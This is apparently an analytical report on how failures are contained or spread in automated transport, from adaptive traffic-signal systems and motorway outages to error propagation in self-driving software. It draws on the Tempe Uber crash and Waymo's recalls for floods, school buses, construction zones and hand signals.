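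SCOOT changes signal timings in small steps to avoid the problems of earlier adaptive systems, which calculated a whole new plan and then switched to it. Each switch disrupted traffic for two or more cycles. Those systems also had to predict traffic many minutes ahead, and the leaflet reports that they did worse than changing plans by time of day. Hunt and colleagues calculated that SCOOT would make some 6,000 phase-change decisions an hour in a network of 50 junctions. A few bad decisions hardly matter, because later ones can reverse them. If the software misses a decision, the last stored timing stays in force.

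Small timing changes give less protection against an error that always points the same way. A detector loop that wrongly reports a permanent queue could give an empty street more green time cycle after cycle. According to Hunt and colleagues, SCOOT usually identifies such a loop and ignores it before the timings go badly wrong, and later versions can substitute historical data for that loop. A defect in SCOOT's core software could affect every installation, since they all run the same core.

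SCATS, the system Dublin uses, works from the gaps between cars. It records the average gap when a lane is carrying its highest flow and treats that as the optimum. Its own version of degree of saturation is

DS = (g − (T − nt)) / g

where g is the green time, n the number of cars, t the optimum gap and T the total of the gaps that the detector measured. If 12 cars pass in a 30-second green, the optimum gap is 1 second and the measured gaps add up to 18 seconds, then 6 seconds of green went unused and the lane was 80% saturated. SCATS keeps updating its record of the highest flow, and McCann calls this self-calibration. The method is a running measurement fed into a fixed formula, so it is machine learning only in a very loose sense.

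### What adaptive control gains

Hunt and colleagues compared SCOOT with fixed-time plans that engineers had recently optimised, using 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry. Instrumented cars drove sixteen fixed routes in four periods of each day, for about ten working days under each method. SCOOT reduced delay by about 12% on average. The comparison was demanding because many cities run plans that are years old, but the laboratory that developed SCOOT also ran the tests.

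Later figures are larger and harder to interpret. The leaflet reports typical delay reductions of 23% in Worcester and 30% in Southampton, compared with junctions that responded to traffic without coordination. In Toronto, SCOOT reduced delay by 14% on average against the existing plans, and by 61% in the unusual traffic after a baseball game. The leaflet also estimates that fixed-time plans lose about 3% of their benefit a year as traffic patterns change. If Toronto's plans were five years old, retiming the signals might have reduced delay on ordinary days by about as much as SCOOT did. However, retiming would have taken an estimated 30 person-years, so part of the benefit of adaptive control is avoiding that work. The leaflet's stated purpose was to tell traffic authorities about SCOOT's advantages, and the government department behind it helped to fund the system's development.

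The evidence for competing systems has the same weakness. *ACS Lite*, a collection of vendors' own descriptions in a US research synthesis, reports that the ACS Lite system cut delay in Houston by 35%. The system adjusts splits and offsets as often as every 5 to 10 minutes and leaves second-by-second control to each junction's controller. BALANCE, a German system in the same collection, uses a genetic algorithm, which generates candidate timings and repeatedly recombines the best ones. BALANCE then gives each local controller an earliest and latest time for every phase change, and the controller sets the exact time within those limits.

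The newest systems differ in how much authority they have over the lights. Google's Green Light infers traffic patterns from Google Maps data and recommends new timings, which a city's engineers can accept or reject. In Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, each junction plans its own green times, relying more on scheduling algorithms than on learning, and sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic it will release. Alibaba's City Brain, first used in Hangzhou, pools camera and other data from across a city and can adjust signals centrally. Engineers can reject a bad recommendation from Green Light, and a bad plan in Surtrac starts at one junction. A central system that applies its own timings has neither limit, so a mistake could reach a whole district within a few signal cycles.

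### The fallback ladder

When part of the system fails, a junction drops to a simpler mode.

| Mode | Usual reason for entering it | Approximate cost compared with adaptive timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored timetable | Loss of the central computer, the link to it or the detectors | 14% more delay with up-to-date plans, 25% with typical ones |
| Isolated operation | Loss of the central computer or the link | 30% to 43% more delay |
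| Flashing red | A fault in the cabinet, or power returning after a cut | Over 40% less capacity at a small junction, and more at a large one |
| Dark signal | Loss of power, or physical damage | At least as bad as flashing red, unless police direct traffic |

The delay figures come from reversing the SCOOT results. If adaptive timing reduces delay by 12%, losing it increases delay by about 14%. In the same way, Worcester's 23% reduction becomes a 30% increase, and Southampton's 30% reduction becomes a 43% increase. These are rough estimates, because nobody measured delay during a failure. They also describe delay rather than capacity. A junction on a stored timetable can serve about as many cars as before if the timetable suits the traffic.

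Flashing red reduces a junction's capacity. Take a junction of two roads with one lane in each direction. On green, two opposing lanes each release a car every 2 seconds, and if one road or the other has green for 80 seconds of a 90-second cycle, the junction serves about 3,200 cars an hour. Under flashing red, every driver has to stop and take turns. If each pair of opposing cars needs 4 seconds, the junction serves 1,800 cars an hour. Extra lanes make the loss worse, because a green signal can release several cars side by side, while drivers at a flashing red still have to work out whose turn it is.

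US engineers can reduce delay by flashing yellow on the main road and red on the side street. This keeps the main road moving, but drivers on the side street have to find gaps in fast traffic. The Texas transport department's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red on every approach when a conflict monitor detects a malfunction, which increases delay but lowers the risk of a crash.

Junctions don't always fall back one level at a time. McCann says engineers in Dublin generally choose in advance whether a junction that loses communications will run in isolation or follow a timetable stored in its own controller. A conflict monitor switches the signals straight to flashing, and a power cut can turn them off immediately, as it did in parts of San Francisco in December 2025.

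Restoring normal signal operation can take longer than falling back to flashing mode. Power cuts in San Antonio in March 2026 left 36 signals flashing red, according to *Power outages cause San Antonio traffic lights to flash for hours* (Santos and Esparza, 2026). The cuts ran from Sunday into Monday, and crews had reset most of the signals by noon on Monday, but they had to visit every junction. If a visit takes half an hour including travel, 36 signals need 18 hours of crew time and 700 need 350 hours. Flashing mode protects each junction, but the need for manual resets slows recovery when many junctions enter it at once.

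Repairing a dark signal may take even longer. In Buffalo, New York, a car crash damaged a signal pole in September 2026, and the junction had no working signal for about nine days. WKBW's *Some Buffalo traffic signals stay broken for weeks* reports two more crashes there before the repair, with an injury reported in the first and an ambulance requested for an arm injury in the second. This local failure plausibly contributed to both crashes, though two are too few to show that it caused them.

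### Two days of the wrong timetable

Early on 4 November 2009, a central computer that Montgomery County, Maryland, had installed in 1980 lost control of about 750 traffic signals. The computer normally lengthened green lights on main roads during rush hour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery computers snarl morning commute again*. Without its commands, the signals kept to their off-peak timings, county council member Floreen wrote in *What's the Story with the Lights?* (2009).

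Off-peak timings are safe, and for much of the day they are correct. At rush hour, a modest difference in green time can cause a jam. Suppose a main road needs 55 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle but gets 40. Each lane can then serve 800 cars an hour instead of 1,100. If 1,000 cars an hour arrive in each lane, its queue grows by 200 cars an hour, and the same happens at one junction after another.

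The Washington Times (2009) reported gridlock during two days of rush hours before engineers reconnected the computer to the signals on Thursday. County officials blamed failed computer equipment that was more than 25 years old, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009). The county had approved a replacement in 2007 and now sped up the work. In a later incident, a leaking air conditioner apparently cut the old computer's power, and NBC Washington reported that the signals did not return to normal until 10 a.m. The new $25 million system took over in 2012.

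The Montgomery County failure was widespread, even though most of the junctions were working. Their lights changed in the proper order, so a conflict monitor would have had nothing to correct. Containment at each junction was designed to stop collisions, and it gave no protection against a timetable that suited a different time of day. The junctions were also not independent, because one computer supplied the timing for all 750 signals.

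A fibre-optic interruption in June 2026 caused a similar problem in the county's newer system. According to Montgomery County's *Montgomery Update* (2026), the traffic centre lost its live view of about 450 signals, but they kept operating to schedule and the county expected no effect on the public. The newer controllers can probably change timetables without instructions from the centre. However, staff could no longer tell from their screens whether a signal had gone out. With thunderstorms possible that evening, the county asked residents to report outages by telephone.

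### Two hours without motorway signs

Dynac, the software that runs the signs, signals and stopped-vehicle detection on England's smart motorways, failed at 8:30 a.m. on 22 February 2023. Auto Express' *Smart motorways suffer ‘unplanned outage’* (2023) reported that the outage affected every part of the network except the east and south-east and lasted until about 10:30. Operators could not set message signs or switch off the Red X signs that were already closing lanes, according to Highways News' *National Highways investigates Smart Motorway outage*. National Highways increased patrols and camera monitoring, and believed that nobody was hurt.

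A motorway has no equivalent of flashing red, so when the signs stop responding, traffic carries on at speed, and a driver who breaks down in a live lane depends on other drivers noticing in time. The fallback is mostly people: traffic officers, camera operators and recovery crews already waiting nearby. National Highways can also lower the speed limit. During a radar fault in June 2024, it limited traffic to 60 mph, according to The Telegraph's *‘Catastrophic failing’ of smart motorway technology puts lives at risk, says whistleblower*. The fault lasted from Sunday afternoon until early Monday afternoon. The whistleblower said it affected huge parts of the country, while National Highways described an intermittent fault first detected on one stretch of the M1.

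The absence of known injuries in 2023 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. National Highways says its radar detects more than 2,000 stopped vehicles a month in live lanes, or nearly three an hour. A two-hour failure across the whole network would therefore leave five or six undetected on average, and most of those drivers would probably avoid a collision anyway. A dozen outages of that length could pass without a death, and the risk would still be unclear.

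Signs can also fail by showing the wrong thing. The Independent's *National Highways apologise after ‘unexpected issues’ with smart motorways* reports that during another outage, a campaigner told reporters her sources had seen random messages on signs. National Highways described the event as a planned outage of its signs and signals. If the sources were right, the signs were operating erratically rather than halting, and switching them off may have been safer, since a false lane closure can make drivers brake or change lanes unnecessarily.

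National Highways gives each scheme several power connections, so a power cut normally affects only a small area. Signs stand every 1,000 to 1,500 metres, and operators can use the next one if one breaks. Neither measure helps when the software behind all the signs fails. The rail and road regulator, ORR, independently checks the radar. It found in 2022 that detection was missing its performance requirements, and in December 2023 that detection was meeting its targets for detection rate, false alarms and speed.

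Those targets cover how well the radar detects vehicles. National Highways measures the radar's availability separately, and reports 98.3% for the year to March 2024, against a target of 98%. The remaining 1.7% is equivalent to about six days a year for each radar. If the radars fail at different times, the gaps are small and scattered around the network, and patrols can cover them. If they all fail together, the whole network is without detection for a total of about six days. A two-hour national outage lowers the annual figure by only about 0.02 percentage points, so an operator could have one every month and still meet the target.

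## How an error passes from one component to the next

The containment premise is that an automated vehicle catches most errors before they affect its motion. Whether it does depends largely on how each component handles bad input from the one before it, so the premise has to hold at each handover. A traffic signal's conflict monitor contains mistakes easily because an engineer can list every pair of green lights that must never appear together, but nobody can write such a list for a car.

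Later components can absorb an error or pass it on. When a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van, the detector may misplace her. If it places her 10 centimetres too far left, the planner's margin of more than a metre around her absorbs the error. If it places her a full metre off, prediction and planning pass the error on, and the car leaves a metre less room than it should.

Components can also amplify an error. A tracker works out speed by comparing positions in successive frames. If the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, a 20-centimetre error in one position becomes an error of 2 metres per second in speed, and a prediction three seconds ahead is then 6 metres out. Averaging over many frames reduces the error, but it takes time that the car may not have.

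Finally, an error can arise at the handover between components that each meet their specification. Suppose the tracker starts a new history whenever an object's label changes, so that a cyclist first mislabeled as a van doesn't inherit the van's speed. Suppose also that the predictor treats any object without a history as stationary. Both rules are reasonable, but together they cause the predictor to treat an object whose label keeps changing as stationary, even while it crosses the road.

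### Five components and a checker

Suppose a car has five components in series, each right 99.9% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five are right in 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of decisions, so about 0.5% are wrong. A checker that catches 99% of the wrong decisions cuts this to 0.005%. At ten decisions a second, that reduces wrong decisions from one every 20 seconds to about one every half hour. If the checker shares a sensor with the car's detector and misses half of the wrong decisions, 0.25% remain, or one every 40 seconds. These numbers are illustrative.

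If the shared sensor accounts for nearly all the misses in that last case, even perfect checker software would leave the figure close to 0.25%, while a separate sensor could bring it most of the way back to 0.005%.

The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that any component's error makes the decision wrong, though margins absorb many errors. It also assumes that each decision is independent of the last. A wrong command that lasts a tenth of a second hardly moves a car, and if errors were independent from one moment to the next, the probability of five wrong decisions in a row would be three in a trillion. But real errors come in runs, and the long runs are the dangerous ones. Glare that hides a cyclist in one frame, for example, usually hides her in the next.

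### How much a car absorbs

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured absorption directly. They ran Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules, in the CARLA simulator. They took 100 scenarios that Pylot had driven normally, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each experiment three times.

| Module disturbed | Mildest noise | Runs that failed | Strongest noise | Runs that failed |
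|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Object boxes resized or shifted by up to 10% | 3% | Up to 50% | 19% |
| Prediction | Path points moved by up to 0.1 m | 1% | Up to 1 m | 45% |
| Planning | Path points moved by up to 0.1 m | 3% | Up to 0.5 m | 31% |

Pylot absorbed at least 97% of the mildest disturbances, which is good evidence for containment. Containment fails as errors outgrow the car's margins, most clearly in prediction. Random noise is also an easier test than errors that always point the same way, since a push to the left in one cycle may cancel a push to the right in the next. In one simulated left turn, the detector placed other cars too far to the left, so the gap seemed safe and Pylot kept accelerating until it hit one.

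That collision came from MoDitector, a tool that searches for crashes in which only one chosen module is wrong. It alters the traffic and weather, and prioritises scenes in which the car comes close to a collision and the chosen module errs more than the others. On average it found 216.7 such crashes, compared with 79 for the best earlier tool. Prediction caused 75.3 of them, planning 71.7, perception 55.3 and control 14.3.

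Wang and colleagues then reran the crashes with correct data in place of the faulty module's output. About 89% of the perception and prediction crashes disappeared. In the rest, the later modules drove unsafely even with correct data. All the planning and control crashes also disappeared, but that is less informative because the "correct" output for those modules was to brake immediately.

Two of the earlier tools generated 363 collisions between them, and only 126 had a single module at fault. In the others, several modules had typically gone wrong before the impact. This fits the series calculation badly, because if module errors were rare and independent, most crashes would involve just one faulty module. Hard scenes probably cause errors in several modules at once, or one module's mistake puts the next in a situation it handles badly. But the tools are designed to find hard scenes, and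 Pylot is only one system, so the proportion on real roads could be quite different.

A component that chooses between options can make things worse when most of the options are good. The learned planner that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, developed generates 60 candidate paths, and a separate selector ranks them and picks one. It scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions on a benchmark of difficult recorded scenes, which works out at such a collision in 1 to 2% of them. Li and colleagues present four failures:

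- The car hit a vehicle that came into view partway through the manoeuvre and that perception missed.
- It followed the vehicle ahead too closely.
- It drifted near the edge of the drivable area.
- The selector ranked an unsafe path above safe ones.

In some scenes most of the candidates were safe and the selector still chose one of the few that weren't. A better selector would fix those cases, but it might not help with the missed vehicle. The selector and the path generator both rely on features from one perception encoder, so this is the shared-sensor problem again. When the researchers made the selector more cautious by tripling the weight it gives to time-to-collision, the collision score rose from 98.8 to 99.1, but the score for progress along the route fell from 90.1 to 88.0.

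Engineers can also design a controller to tolerate expected detection errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of a car following another whose speed kept changing, with a detector that intermittently lost the car ahead. Four controllers kept the gap under control when the detector lost the car about 11% of the time, though some did much better than others. At about 43%, the three conventional controllers became unstable, with collisions about 4 and 7 seconds into the simulation. The fourth, built to handle these errors, stayed stable. When the detector loses the car ahead, this controller stops using the distance reading and responds more strongly to the difference in speed.

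That strategy works only if the controller receives a signal that the detection has dropped out, and a detector that never registered the cyclist sends no such signal. Yan and colleagues also assumed that the controller still gets a noisy speed reading during the gaps and that engineers know the error rates in advance. They concede that these rates vary with weather, traffic and light, and that their model leaves out other errors, such as a constant bias.

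Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, estimated how perception and driving errors add up across 9,100 hours of driving. Their model car switches at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, moving fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. Most of the rates of these changes come from recordings of human drivers. Perception may overlook a hazard for a while, and the "driving policy" (the planner and any safety monitor) may respond wrongly even to a hazard that perception has detected.

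When the driving policy never mishandled a hazard detected on time and perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident was 0.1%. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a serious accident was 1.2% and that of a minor one slightly over 2%. When both could fail, a tenfold change in the rate of overlooked hazards made almost no difference. Popov and colleagues attribute this to "defense in depth", because perception and policy would both have to mishandle the same hazard, which is unlikely at the rates they chose.

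Perception matters so little in this model partly because it assumes that the car eventually detects every hazard and, in the combined runs, that no accident can happen before it does. The recorded drivers braked for something roughly once a minute or more, so a car that overlooks one hazard in 1,000 would overlook at least several hundred in 9,100 hours. Yet its chance of any accident is about 0.2%, so nearly every overlooked hazard in the model ends harmlessly. Popov and colleagues say that one miss in 1,000 is probably very optimistic, and that engineers cannot yet measure some of the other rates. The model is more useful for finding which rates matter than for predicting how often a real car will crash.

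### The crash in Tempe

In 2018, a test car detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before hitting her, but none of its safeguards stopped it. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, it was travelling at 45 mph along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

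Uber's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its classification several times and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's lane. According to *Blind Spot*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, each reclassification also reset the tracking. A person walking at a normal pace covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so the sensors recorded ample evidence of steady movement towards the car's lane, but the software repeatedly discarded it.

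At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to swerve around what it had classed as a stationary obstacle. Moments later, it used lidar data to identify a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan, but it still did not brake hard. By *Blind Spot*'s timing, the system warned the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. A second before that warning, the car was travelling at 40 mph.

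The operator had been looking down towards her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

| Barrier | What it could have done | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and prediction | Revealed a steady crossing path seconds earlier | Each new label wiped out the object's history |
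| Uber's own emergency braking | Reduced the speed of the impact | The design ruled it out once a crash was unavoidable |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Warned the operator or braked separately from Uber's software | Uber had switched both off |
| The operator | Avoided the crash or softened it | She was looking at her phone |

Hard braking from 45 mph on a dry road takes about 30 metres, and the car first detected Herzberg from more than 110 metres away. It could have started braking as late as about 1.5 seconds before impact and still stopped just short of her. Even at 1.2 seconds, full braking would have cut the impact speed to between 10 and 20 mph. These rough figures show how much difference the rule against emergency braking made. The NTSB concluded that the rule had made the tests riskier.

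The car had four barriers on paper, but three of them depended in practice on the operator, because Uber counted on her to intervene where its software could not. Uber told investigators that it disabled Volvo's braking because it was incompatible with Uber's own system at the time, Streetsblog USA reported. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's own emergency manoeuvres had behaved erratically. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported.

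The operator was a poor choice for the last line of defence because of a weakness most people share. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely needs help. A human checker is therefore likely to get worse as the system improves, so the check is not independent of the system. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

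The car that hit Herzberg was a prototype. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software drove. Uber also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, early enough to stop, but this is Uber's own claim. Today's robotaxis have no operator at the wheel, so their makers have to build the final safeguard into the car, as Waymo does with a layer that checks every trajectory. End-to-end networks can also pass on evidence that an object is moving without first classifying it. Misclassification still happens, however. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco misjudged a collision and dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

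### Accidents without a broken part

In the Tempe crash, the classifier failed because it never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The later steps are harder to count as component failures. If the tracker was designed to discard an object's history whenever its label changed, it worked correctly each time. The braking system followed its design, and Volvo's system stayed off because Uber had turned it off. Making these last three parts more reliable at doing what they were set up to do would not have saved Herzberg.

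Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built an approach to safety around such cases. Leveson (2004) argues that most accident models, which describe a chain of events, work well for failures of physical parts and for relatively simple systems, but less well for newer kinds of system. Her lecture notes, *Software System Safety* (2004), distinguish accidents caused by failed components from accidents caused by interactions among components, which can happen even when no component has failed. She concludes that "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in Understanding Society, *System safety engineering*, 2014).

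Her method treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts write down a constraint on the whole system, then work out which component enforces it and how that enforcement could fail. For the car in Tempe, one constraint might be that it must slow down for anything that could enter its path, whatever the label. The classifier was supposed to name objects, the predictor to extend their paths, and the planner to avoid the predicted paths. None of them had to respond to an unidentified object getting closer. An analyst could have found that gap without any data on how often the classifier failed.

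The *STPA Primer*, a guide to Leveson's technique for analysing hazards, claims that the technique finds every cause that traditional techniques find, and more. That claim comes from the method's supporters, and a longer list of causes does not tell engineers which ones are common. Popov and colleagues' model, by contrast, attaches a rate to each failure but includes only the failures its builders thought of. Test tools can have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues attribute a crash to a module only if exactly one module exceeded its error threshold in the final half second. A crash in which every module stayed within its limits would therefore go unattributed, as would one in which several failed. A crash like Tempe, where the important errors began seconds earlier, might also go unattributed.

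Leveson's approach also casts doubt on redundancy as the main defence. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make systems safe. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Uber's reliance on its operator fits the point about risk-taking, because her presence made it easier to do without the other barriers.

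This verdict seems too harsh for road vehicles. A car needs a second way to brake, and Volvo's system might well have helped in Tempe because it was separate from Uber's. But Dulac and colleagues are right that some measures work without anyone having predicted the cause of an accident. Their example is a lifeboat, which is useful whatever sinks the ship. For a car, slowing down near any object it cannot identify would serve a similar purpose. A car braking hard stops in about 13 metres from 30 mph and nearly 30 metres from 45 mph, whether the mistake began in the classifier, the tracker or the handover between them. The drawback is that the car would also slow down for many harmless objects, such as plastic bags.

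## Floods, closed lanes and hand signals: situations no component was built for

A rule to slow down near anything unidentified would probably have helped in Tempe, but slowing down was not enough in San Antonio, where a Waymo car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026. The car had already detected "potentially untraversable flood water", according to the company's filing with NHTSA. It drove in because its software did not make it stop after that detection, not because it missed or mislabelled the water.

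A system can fail when a situation falls outside every component's task. Suppose a car with the classic chain of components approaches a flooded dip in the road. Its detector is built to detect things with an outline, such as cars and cyclists, and correctly reports none. The tracker and the predictor have nothing to process, so the planner treats the road as empty and plans a path along it, which the controller follows accurately. The car drives into the water even though every component meets its specification. Engineers can add a water detector, but they also have to decide what the planner should do about water of unknown depth.

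### Judging water from a moving car

Even detecting the water can be difficult. From a car's height, a wet road and a deep pool can both look like a reflection of the sky and bounce laser pulses away from the lidar.

Depth matters more, and the car's cameras, lidar and radar cannot measure it through muddy water, which can look the same at 10 centimetres deep as at 50. A two-tonne car floats once it displaces two cubic metres of water. If its underside covers 9 square metres, this happens when the water rises about 22 centimetres above the underside, or roughly 40 centimetres above the road. Moving water can push the car sideways before it floats, because the tyres lose grip as the water takes some of the car's weight.

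In principle, a car could use a detailed map to work out how deep the water is. If the map stores the height of the road and the car can locate the water's edge, the greatest depth is the difference in height between the edge and the lowest point of the dip. This assumes that the water is level and that the flood has not washed the road away. Human drivers often use the simpler method of watching what happens to the car in front.

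Even with a good estimate of the water's depth, a car must still decide whether to stop. At 40 mph on a wet road, it needs a little over 30 metres to stop, and another vehicle may hit it from behind. Waymo's filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The filing gives no cause. Perhaps the software gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, which would explain why the filing mentions only such roads.

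### San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the incident. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, but it did not make them better at judging water. NHTSA (2026) recorded that the permanent remedy was still under development.

A storm in Atlanta on 20 May exposed a weakness in the interim remedy. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory. Waymo's weather monitoring uses other inputs besides official alerts, but those did not keep its cars out of the water either. The company said one car needed recovery and a handful of others were "temporarily waylaid".

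Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for AJC, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first tried to pull over for safety but chose a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. The third time, it got stuck under a bridge. Knudsen said cars in the left lane were getting through easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper. The other cars' progress was good evidence about depth, and the software either did not use it or gave it too little weight.

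AJC also asked how a Waymo would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. Weather controls would not help in that case, because the street could flood on a sunny day with the whole fleet in normal service.

On 18 November, 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, and shortly after 11 a.m. it suspended service across the Bay Area. At least five of its cars still stopped on flooded streets, according to the mayor, Daniel Lurie. One sat in the shallower lane at Oak and Cole streets and blocked traffic that could have used it. Another stopped with a passenger inside at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue,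 and staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

Waymo resumed service the next day. It acted earlier when the next storms approached, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecast rain and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### Driving in or stopping short

In April, a car in San Antonio drove into water it should have avoided. The cars in San Francisco made nearly the opposite mistake in November, stopping where other drivers were still getting through. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) called them seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water and described one that stood in a flooded crosswalk while traffic drove around it. Greater caution after the recall may explain part of the change, though the streets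 and the storm also differed.

A car that can't measure depth has to accept some risk of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, D the cost of driving into deep water, and S the cost of stopping for shallow water. Stopping is the better choice when

p × D > (1 − p) × S

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep is above about 2%. Suppose that in one storm, 500 cars each meet a patch of water with a 3% chance of being too deep. All 500 stop. About 15 of them avoid deep water, and the other 485 are stopped on streets they could have driven along.

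The formula also treats each stop as a separate event. In a city, 485 blocked streets probably do more than 485 times the harm of one, because ambulances and other traffic lose their alternative routes. A threshold that is right for one car can therefore be too cautious for a fleet. Better depth estimates would leave fewer patches of uncertain depth, and earlier detection would let more cars take another street before they reached the water.

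### Buses, cones and smoke

Two of Waymo's other recalls involved sensible goals that its software ranked in the wrong order. The clearer case is the school bus recall of December 2025, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's cars were supposed to wait while a school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but they also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two goals came into conflict after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes classed a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and moved it on.

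The feature that caused the problem was already in the cars before the August release. Testing the new predictor alone might have shown only that its predictions had improved. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the problem, and had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. But most of the violations now under federal review came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed.

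Waymo's June 2026 recall concerned 13 incidents in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs they did not recognise, an ordinary detection failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes those entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A closed lane is often empty, so the software can treat it as a good way round a hazard unless it gives enough weight to the closure.

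Nobody was hurt, but Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo with his fiancée that month when it drove through a construction zone, told CBS News that the car sped up and he thought they would die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo suspended freeway driving on 19 May and began updating the software on 16 June. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

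Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Like floodwater, smoke has no fixed outline, and its appearance may not show whether a car can safely drive through it.

### Freeways again, and a police officer's signal

The incursions continued after Waymo's June update. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

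In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break but staying behind the police car anyway. He argues that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following. Drivers wave each other through junctions and work out who goes first when traffic lights fail, and they usually manage without a rule for the exact situation.

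On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department told CBS News that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. It will consider lifting the ban when Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

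Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

Those 11 incidents took place over 40 days, while the 13 in the spring took place over 38. The number of vehicles under recall had grown by 16%, so the daily rate per vehicle fell by about 30%. With so few incidents, chance could easily produce a difference that large, and the comparison doesn't account for how many miles the cars drove on freeways. The drop gives little reason to think the June update solved the problem.

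The second November recall concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a Waymo stopped on 8 May when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction appeared clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes what is probably the same collision, in Austin at 8 mph, with only property damage.

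The car needed to retain the officer's instruction while traffic hid the officer, and it needed a rule for when the instruction expired. A more accurate detector would not have helped during that time. Uber's software in Tempe likewise discarded its earlier observations. Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November.

### The same defect in every car

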